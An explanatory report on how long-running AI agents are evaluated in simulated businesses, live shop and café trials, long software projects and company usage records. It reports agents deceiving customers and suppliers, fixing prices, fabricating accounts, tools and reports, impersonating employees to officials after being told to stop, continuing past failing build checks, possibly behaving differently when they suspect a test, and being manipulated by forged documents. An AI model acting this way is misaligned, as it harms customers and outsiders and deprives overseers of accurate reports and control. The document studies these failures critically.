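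Software also simulates the suppliers and customers. When the agent writes to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply using information about the company from the web. GPT-4o also sets each product's reference price, its normal sales and how sharply sales fall when the price rises. The program adjusts these sales for the weekday, season and weather, then adds random variation.

Later simulations work similarly. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 to run up to four online stores through a simulated 2026, and each tool use also takes up simulated minutes. A year of tool results overflows the context window many times, so the harness deletes the oldest turns first. The agent must therefore cope with losing a year's worth of history, even though the run is short in real time.

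### The first Vending-Bench

None of the subtasks was difficult, but results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. The only person who tried the task, for five hours and without preparation, reached $844, more than seven of the nine models averaged.

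Many of the collapses began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to restock the machine and got an error, because the delivery came later in the day. A person would probably have checked again that evening. In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began describing tool calls in prose instead of making them, and didn't make a valid one for about 1,300 messages.

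Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full context window caused these failures. Each agent could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Sonnet filled this window after 51 days on average but kept selling until day 102. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends largely on one unusual model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.8. Once the window is full, the agent also starts to lose its oldest messages, which could cause harm weeks later. The logs are stronger evidence against a full window as the cause of the failures, because they show agents misreading a delivery notice that they could still see. The agents then kept building on the mistake, much like the models in the running-total task.

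### Vending-Bench 2

The second version runs for a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. It has dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, so the agent has to negotiate and keep alternatives ready. Andon Labs based some of these problems on vending machines that agents run in real workplaces.

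In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, which averages five runs per model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models that week, with six runs each.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of a "good" result ($63,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
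| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 | 14% |

There were too few runs to rank the models in the middle of the table reliably. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, which is within the margin given for Opus 5 alone. Gains over a longer period are clearer. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the leading model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, earned $8,017, so the best score almost doubled in about seven months.

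The $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year, as reported by the research group Epoch AI. It is based on the developers' calculation that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, not on results from human players. This presumably leaves the first two months for finding products and suppliers. If either number is too high, the models are closer to a good result than the table suggests.

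The developers think the best models no longer struggle to stay coherent for a year, but lack the analytical skill to find the best products and prices. The benchmark's own page gives a more cautious assessment, that frontier models manage the year "with varying degrees of success". Stronger models also handle suppliers better than weaker ones. GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It once paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

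Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email each other. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three earned less than they had on their own, as expected when rivals can undercut each other.

### An online shop with delayed consequences

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, found that agents had much more trouble running a simulated online shop for a year. The simulation uses 98,843 products from the wholesale marketplace of Alibaba, where several of the researchers work, and the recorded demand for each product from June 2025 to May 2026. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, can offer 50 products at a time and acts twice a day.

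The shop holds no stock. When a customer places an order, the agent pays the supplier at once but receives the sale price up to a week after delivery. A shop that is selling well can therefore run out of cash. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late. With the slowest normal delivery, a bad review can appear almost 12 days after the order, or 24 decisions later. By then, the agent may have sold the same faulty product many more times.

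The expected number of orders for a product in any hour is

*D* × *w* × *r* × *ℓ* × (*p*/*p*₀)^(−*ε*)

where *D* is the product's recorded demand that day and *w* is the weight given to that hour. The shop's rating determines *r*, and the age of the listing determines *ℓ*, which rises for two weeks and then slowly declines. The last factor compares the agent's price *p* with a reference price *p*₀. If *ε* is 2, for example, charging 10% more than the reference price cuts orders by 17%.

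Because *r* applies to the whole shop, one bad product reduces the sales of all the others. A new shop has a rating of 4.0, and under the simulation's formula a single bad review lowers it to 3.73, which cuts demand for every product by 20%. Three trouble-free orders would raise the rating to about 3.82 and bring demand back to normal, but returning to 4.0 would take about 12. An agent that doesn't connect the drop in sales with the review may lower its prices or replace the wrong products.

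Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses, a minimal one called ReAct and a fuller one called Hermes. The best combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, finished with average net assets of 59,460 yuan. This was 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan averaged by three people with no experience in online selling. A simple program that followed fixed rules beat six of the 16 combinations.

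The human baseline is imprecise because it comes from only three people, and they spread the work over five days. Still, the gap is nearly fourfold. Qwen3.7-Max's results also varied widely across its three runs, so its first-place ranking is uncertain.

Many agents gradually stopped working. The people acted at every opportunity, while one combination acted at only 10.6% of opportunities in its least active 30 days. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, and it took no action at 355 of the 523 remaining opportunities. False beliefs also had lasting effects. Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, which doesn't happen in the simulation, and its range shrank from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped adding products.

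GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness used its tools almost as often as the people did, but it finished with only 19% as much in net assets. People offered more expensive products as their cash grew, and they followed the seasons more closely than the model did.

### Why the two benchmarks can disagree

Andon Labs' view that coherence is largely solved and Shi and colleagues' finding that it often fails may both be right. A vending machine has few slots, so an agent that finds good products and a reliable supplier can repeat the same routine for months. In the online shop, listings lose exposure with age and demand shifts from electric fans to hot-water bottles, so an agent that settles into a routine can do poorly.

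The tests also used different models and harnesses. Shi and colleagues' study appeared in July 2026 and doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Switching from the minimal harness to Hermes raised average net assets by 53%, so a better harness might close part of the gap with people. Astra's 25% in the first test can't be compared with Qwen's 27.3% in the second, because Astra's score is a share of a calculated target and Qwen's is a share of what three beginners earned.

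A final balance doesn't show which skills an agent lacks. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending operations of different sizes, criticizes earlier benchmarks for this. *E-Commerce Bench* therefore scores negotiation, fraud avoidance, cash flow and three other abilities separately. Two agents with the same balance may need different supervision if one pays fraudulent suppliers and the other stops working partway through the run.

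### A simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study for the company Emergence AI, put groups of ten agents in separate copies of a simulated town. The town had more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and live weather and news from New York. Agents could move around, trade credits, write in public and vote on new rules. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software still let agents do these things.

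The simulation ran in real time, with its clock synchronised to New York's, and each run lasted 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Assaults, thefts and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate, with real dissent |
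| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, all dead within four days | Rose fast until the collapse | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Few | No votes |
| All four | 3 of 10 | 237, mostly early on | The most votes, often split |

Akkil and colleagues also looked for lies. They used a language model to flag suspicious statements, then checked those against the town's records. The peaceful Claude town had the most confirmed cases of agents begging for credits while hiding what they had, at 18 compared with four in the Grok town. But the Claude agents also lived much longer, for a total of 150 agent-days (ten agents over 15 days), compared with at most 40 for the Grok agents. That works out to 0.12 such lies per agent per day in the Claude town and at least 0.10 in the Grok town, so the two groups may have told such lies at similar rates.

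The company argues that safety depends on the whole population of agents, because agents adopt the norms of those around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents, which had no violations in their own town, had a few in the mixed one.

These numbers are too small to support that argument. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions and committed three violations, all by the same agent. Different roles or a different first quarrel might have reversed the comparison.

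Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, though they don't say how many, and published figures from one representative run of each. They say the general outcome was the same each time, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. A single run can show that it is possible for a town of agents to die out in four days, but not how likely that is. Ten agents in one town aren't ten independent tests, because one agent's attack can provoke all the others.

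Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, presents the town as a way to study effects that build up over weeks. But the differences between the towns were clear within the first week, so the experiment provides little evidence of problems that take longer to develop. It also used cheaper models rather than their makers' best ones.

### Validity

Simulated customers follow the assumptions of whoever programmed them. In the first Vending-Bench, another language model estimated how price affects sales. *MerchantBench* has better evidence for demand because it uses figures from a real marketplace, but a formula still determines how customers react to the agent. The simulation doesn't include customers warning friends about the shop or people starting rival shops. An agent may therefore earn more by finding quirks in the formula that a real market doesn't have.

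Such a world may also reward ruthless conduct that would hurt a real business. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, because "every dollar matters". In the Arena, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. GPT-5.6 Sol later proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The three models Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

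The developers had told the agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so this conduct doesn't show how they would treat customers under ordinary instructions. It does make the leaderboard harder to interpret, because the benchmark counts an unpaid refund as profit, whereas a real shop that withheld refunds would face complaints, payment reversals and perhaps a court case. A more honest model can score lower for that reason alone. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned than its recent predecessors but much worse at the benchmark than Opus 4.7. A post collected by the link site Backlist attributes part of the drop to the model's weakness against adversarial agents, so honesty may not be the main cause.

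Agents may also suspect that they are in a test. Andon Labs described Opus 4.8 in its notes as "scared of getting caught", and the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin, quoted by Futurism, thinks that recent models have a good grasp of their situation. An agent that suspects a test might cheat freely because it thinks no real customer will suffer, or behave well because it expects someone to read the log. In either case, the results wouldn't reliably show how the same agent acts when it believes the customers are real.

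Compressing time leaves out some causes of failure. A simulated year includes a year's worth of decisions, but only a few hours in which a real service could break down, a password could expire or a developer could replace the model. Any changes during the simulation are ones that someone planned. In *MerchantBench*, every supplier problem ends within four weeks, whereas a real supplier may raise its prices permanently. The failure rate per decision from such a test may carry over to a real job, but the failure rate per month probably won't.

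The running coach would be fairly easy to simulate. A developer could write a program that plays a runner who injures a calf in week 10, then repeat the 26-week simulation 300 times in a few days. The developer could then measure how often the coach forgets the injury by week 20, which would take years of runners' time in a live study. The simulation couldn't show whether the coach's plans are safe, because the developer would have chosen how fast the calf heals.

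## Live trials lasting weeks or months

In a live trial, an agent deals with real customers, suppliers and employees, and with events that no developer planned, but people usually step in before a mistake becomes expensive. Much of the evidence comes from small businesses set up by Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

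Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, Claudius, whose email tool could not send real messages. The trial therefore tested how Claudius priced goods and handled customers, but hardly tested whether it could deal with outside suppliers.

Claudius lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other employees wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes, which it then sold below cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

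Employees also talked Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have lost track of the decision, or remembered it and given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic blames both the model's training to be helpful and its weak memory.

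The strangest episode began on March 31, when Claudius invented a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security had explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Claudius then went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

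### More machines and a chief executive

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies and tried six AI models. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff intervened regularly.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then used that credit to pay the $1,000. The shop had received nothing and owed the customer $48,987 in goods. The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the promotion was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

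Other agents made up facts to satisfy a request. One running on GPT-5 described in detail a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept claiming it was real when a founder of Andon Labs challenged it. Another, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, made up a safety inspection report with a date and findings. Such errors are hard to notice unless someone already knows the truth, as the founders did in both cases.

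Anthropic and Andon Labs meanwhile kept changing Claudius. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, covers Claudius's move to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and its expansion to New York and London. Claudius gained customer records, reminders and a web browser, and could now see what each item had cost. It still could not pay for anything without a person. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, and a third designed and ordered merchandise.

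| Problem in the first phase | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and delivery times made up on the spot | Claudius had to research both before answering | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Goods sold below cost | The inventory showed the purchase price | Anthropic did not measure this change separately |
| Discounts and gifts on request | The chief executive had to approve them | Discounts fell by about 80% and gifts by half, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled |

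Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic credits the required research most, and thinks the chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped little and may have been a hindrance. Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared Claudius's blind spots, as the theory predicts for copies used as checkers. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. One status message put the gap between sales of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

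The trial can't show which change made the shop profitable, because the model, tools, instructions and locations all changed within a few months. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of haggling, which may have made Claudius's job easier.

Claudius remained easy to mislead. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius offered a colleague $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed to speak for a whole department, and Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive. People had to reverse the decision.

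Anthropic then lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested it more aggressively. They persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In a passage of the Journal's story that a reader posted on Hacker News, someone presents a forged document in which the company's board suspends the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour Cash discussed the document with Claudius and accepted it. Checking it against any record outside the chat would have exposed the forgery.

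### A shop and a café with employees

Andon Labs' next businesses had human staff and ordinary customers. In the common design, a lead agent acts as chief executive and the agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages, according to Fortune (2026). The company also tests how well models run a radio station, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*.

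Andon Market opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. Its manager, an AI agent called Luna, started on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna found painters, chose the stock and interviewed applicants. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and got an employee to come in at the last minute. Later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

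KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop soon lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed to make around $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg. If that figure refers to sales, it looks too low. Rent is about $250 a day and one employee working eight hours at $23 an hour costs $184, which leaves $66 for goods and all other expenses. In September, five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an SFGATE article whose headline described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

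One staffing problem lasted for months. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook with guidelines for such cases, but the handbook was no longer in its memory. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna decided to dismiss the employee only after Andon Labs' staff reminded it of the handbook. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

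This is one of the few published cases of an agent losing its own rules in a real job. The shop kept opening and Luna kept answering messages, so there was no sign that the handbook was gone. Without the reminder from a person, the employee might still be working there, though headlines credited the dismissal to Luna.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April, run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf for customers. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in an Andon Labs employee's name because it expected officials to answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did so again in another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's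 *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

Mona may have lost the instruction, or it may have read the ban as covering only the first colleague. In the first case, pinning the instruction so that compaction doesn't remove it would help. In the second, Andon Labs would have to word the rule more broadly or block messages sent under a person's name. The experiment also harmed outsiders, which Willison objects to. The officials who handle licence applications never agreed to take part.

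Reports of the café's finances differed greatly depending on their date. PYMNTS described a boom after 14 days, with more than $4,000 in sales, or about $290 a day. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) put sales at over $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget above $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's takings.

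Ten purchases would have to average $29 each to match the first fortnight, which is a lot for coffee and a sandwich. Curiosity probably drove much of the early trade. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the San Francisco shop's 13th day, says that novelty brings people in only once. A two-week trial of either business would have missed the decline. Even after seven months, Andon Labs can't separate the effects of Mona's mistakes from the ordinary difficulty of running a new café, because it has no similar café with a human manager for comparison.

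### The AI Village

The nonprofit Sage started the AI Village in April 2025. It gives several models their own computers and a shared chat, then sets them an open-ended goal. The first group had to raise money for a charity of its choice and collected about $2,000 in a month. Another group had to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. Its event in a San Francisco park, hosted by a human volunteer, drew 23 people.

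Errors spread through the shared chat. When one agent mentioned a contact list that did not exist, others made plans that depended on it. Sage has since brought in newer models, but it has also changed the goals, so a better result in a later round may reflect an easier goal as much as a better model.

### Long software runs

Long runs with little supervision are more practical in software than in a café, because a program can check much of the work there within minutes.

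The largest of these trials produce more code than anyone can read. The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days with one supervising engineer. To keep up with nearly 49,000 lines a day, the engineer would have had to read more than one line a second for 12 hours every day. Confidence in the result therefore has to come mainly from automatic tests. Such tests suit a port well because the new version should behave exactly like the old one. But tests that compare the two versions are a poor measure of whether people can understand and maintain the new code.

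In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into a form a computer can run. After two weeks and about $20,000 in model fees, they had written roughly 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel. It had to pass large test suites that other people had written for existing compilers.

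Carlini designed the tests that guided the work and left the coding to the agents. At one stage all the agents got stuck on the same fault in the Linux build and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini changed the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the files and the new compiler only the rest, which let each agent look for faults in different files. The finished compiler still needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran slower than those GCC compiled with all optimisation switched off. Soon after the release, users reported that on some machines it failed to compile a beginner's program that prints a greeting, because it could not find the standard files.

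Cursor, which sells a coding tool, announced in January 2026 that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser and had written over a million lines of code. Some agents planned tasks and others carried them out. Developers who downloaded the code found that it did not compile and that the project's automatic build checks had been failing. The agents had kept adding code despite the failures. Cursor later repaired the build.

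Jason Gorman, a software developer and trainer, argues that many such successes are silent failures. The browser fit that description, at least on the day it was announced. The compiler is stronger evidence against his claim, because outsiders wrote its tests before the project began and anyone can run the published code, which is also why its faults became public quickly. Still, a test suite covers only what its writers thought to test. To establish how common silent failures are, someone would have to try to use every announced project, including those that attracted no attention.

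A slower alternative is to have a human review the agents' changes. In one person's account of using agents to maintain eight code repositories for five months, a human approved every change before it was merged into the main version. The good condition of the main version thus reflects the work of both the agents and the reviewer. The number of rejected changes would be better evidence of how well the agents themselves performed.

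### Keeping a run alive

Durable execution means resuming a crashed run from a log stored outside the harness. Resuming is difficult if the harness crashed after acting but before recording the result.

Suppose an agent orders 40 boxes of snacks and the harness crashes before the supplier's confirmation arrives. If the new process orders again, the shop may receive 80 boxes, but if it doesn't, the shop may receive none. To avoid this, the harness usually creates a unique order number and saves it before sending the order. After a crash it sends the same number again, and a supplier that recognises the number ignores the duplicate. Such a request is called idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as making it once. The harness has to store the number itself, because a model that is only told to continue may well write a new order. If the supplier's system doesn't support such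 numbers, the agent should check for an existing order before trying again.

Waiting for people needs similar care. In one of Andon Labs' vending businesses, customers wanted refunds, which staff handled by hand. After half an hour without an answer from the staff, the chief executive agent was writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filling its records with useless notes and tasks. A better harness saves the request, sets a deadline and lets the agent sleep until someone replies or the deadline passes. Because the agent isn't running while it waits, it can't escalate in this way and incurs no model fees.

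The facts may change while the agent waits for approval. A manager may approve an order on Thursday based on Monday's price. The harness can tie the approval to an exact product, quantity and maximum price, and have the agent check all three again just before it pays. The agents in the first Vending-Bench needed a similar check when they took a delivery date in an email as proof that the goods had arrived.

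Durable execution does not make an agent's decisions correct. If the harness of the agent that sold $50 of credit for $1 had crashed repeatedly during the promotion, perfect durable execution would have let the agent resume at the right customer each time and keep selling at that price. Luna's shop kept running while the handbook was missing, so a record of uninterrupted operation would have looked the same as if the handbook had been there.

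Simple independent checks can catch such mistakes in a shop. A few lines of code can reject any price below the purchase cost, and the bank's records can confirm a payment. A fixed payment address would have prevented Claudius from sending customers to an account it had made up. Andon Labs used other models to monitor its agents as they worked, but these models received only a short stretch of messages at a time and often could not determine whether a statement was true. The company therefore also used a reasoning model to review longer stretches of the logs afterwards. This review can find problems that develop slowly, but it comes too late to stop a purchase.

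Fixed rules cover only the mistakes someone foresaw. A price floor would have blocked the $1 Cybertruck but not the 120 eggs.

### Helpers, customers and publicity

Several of the worst mistakes in these trials did no damage because a person stopped them. Someone made a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person had to complete every purchase. Human review also stopped an agent's email to MIT asking to license algorithms for an invented client. Real companies have such controls too, so they are no reason to dismiss the trials. But the published profits and losses come from businesses with these controls, and an owner who lets an agent spend money unsupervised should expect worse results.

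The customers were also unusual. At most of the vending machines, employees of AI companies tried to trick the agents, often several times a day, which made conditions harsher than in normal trade. The shop and the café had an advantage because many visitors came to see the AI. Nearly all these businesses also used Andon Labs' own software, so some of the failures may have been caused by that company's harness. The failure involving two users with identical names is one example, because the harness showed the agent nothing else to tell them apart.

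Andon Labs also decides which stories to publish. Its founders say they run the shop to find out where agents fail, and *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), in the Observer, quotes their plan to monitor every interaction. Barmann sees little purpose in the shop beyond marketing. Both motives are possible, but neither gives the company a reason to publish a representative sample. Errors like the eggs without a stove make better stories than a month of correct invoices, so readers may underestimate the agents' abilities. They may also overestimate the agents' independence, because routine human help attracts little attention. Anthropic acknowledges that its shop agents still needed "a great deal of human support", but doesn't say how many hours that took, so readers can't work out whether Claudius earned more than its helpers cost.

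## Company records and incident reports

Companies that use agents in their own work have records of far more tasks than any shop or café trial has produced, and the tasks come from people who need the results. Most of these tasks take hours, so the records are only indirect evidence about jobs that last months. Incident reports add some evidence of how long a serious failure can go unnoticed.

### OpenAI's research staff

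In September 2026, OpenAI published the first of two reports on how its research staff use coding agents. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. An "agentic classifier", an agent that examines records of other agents' work, judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

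In the six months this first report covers, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The published figure doesn't separate brief clarifications from corrections of plans that were about to fail.

In the second report, from November, OpenAI estimates that success rates for agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI changed its method between the reports, so the two sets of figures don't form one continuous series.

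In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents still failed about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks when they worked alone. This failure rate is compatible with the announcement because OpenAI's definition of the intern allows for human direction and includes no success rate.

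The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for broad categories between August and October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds the rates for two of the narrower categories.

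| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| *Broad categories* | |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| *Particular tasks* | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

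Monitoring a training run has the highest success rate and is the task most like the work of an always-on agent, which mostly waits and has to recognise when something needs attention. But software can compare a training run's measurements with expected values, whereas the running coach may have to recognise trouble from a runner's casual remark. A monitor that fails one time in five also still needs a backup.

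By October, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days (about 46 hours) per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Two-thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times, so the total could come almost entirely from short parallel runs and isn't evidence that any single agent stayed on one job for long.

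The staff find the agents useful despite the failures. In one internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer. These researchers can recognise and discard bad results. An owner who can't judge the work would get much less from an agent that succeeds half the time.

### How the choice of tasks affects the rate

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, suppose researchers gave agents 20 monitoring jobs for every 80 serving-code jobs in March, and 60 for every 40 in October. If the success rate for each kind of work was at its October level in both months, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

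Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. The September report describes such a shift towards longer and higher-level assignments. So the published rates can't show whether changes in delegation make the improvement look larger or smaller than it is.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes also makes the overall success rate uncertain. If 20 of every 100 tasks ended unclearly and agents succeeded in 46% of the other 80, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The unclear tasks are probably not a random sample, because some work is harder to check. Software can confirm that a training run started, but it may take weeks to find out whether an analysis was sound.

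The classifier can also miss mistakes that nobody notices during the session. TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. If a researcher finds such a mistake later, the classifier may already have counted the task as a success. Having people who used the results review a sample of tasks a month later would show how common this is.

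### Google and Anthropic

Google published a similar chart of success by task length when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development from using AI. Some parts of this work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

People inside Google disagreed about how well Gemini 4 worked in practice. *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, a Bloomberg report published in Business Standard before the release, cited unnamed people who said that the model did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it, particularly on some coding tasks. Google denied that the model was underperforming, and another employee denied that it struggled with messy real-world code. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence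 of a model's reliability, but they suggest that benchmark scores hadn't settled the question even for people with access to the model.

The most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic concerns the speed of its research, not the reliability of a single agent. METR investigated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. According to thezvi's blog post on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Some of the findings behind its conclusions were redacted.

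The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano dispute that estimate, finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Even a true doubling of research speed would be weak evidence that an agent can work unattended. A laboratory can gain a great deal from agents that fail most of their long tasks if its staff discover the failures quickly and with little effort, which the owner of a personal agent often can't do.

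### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

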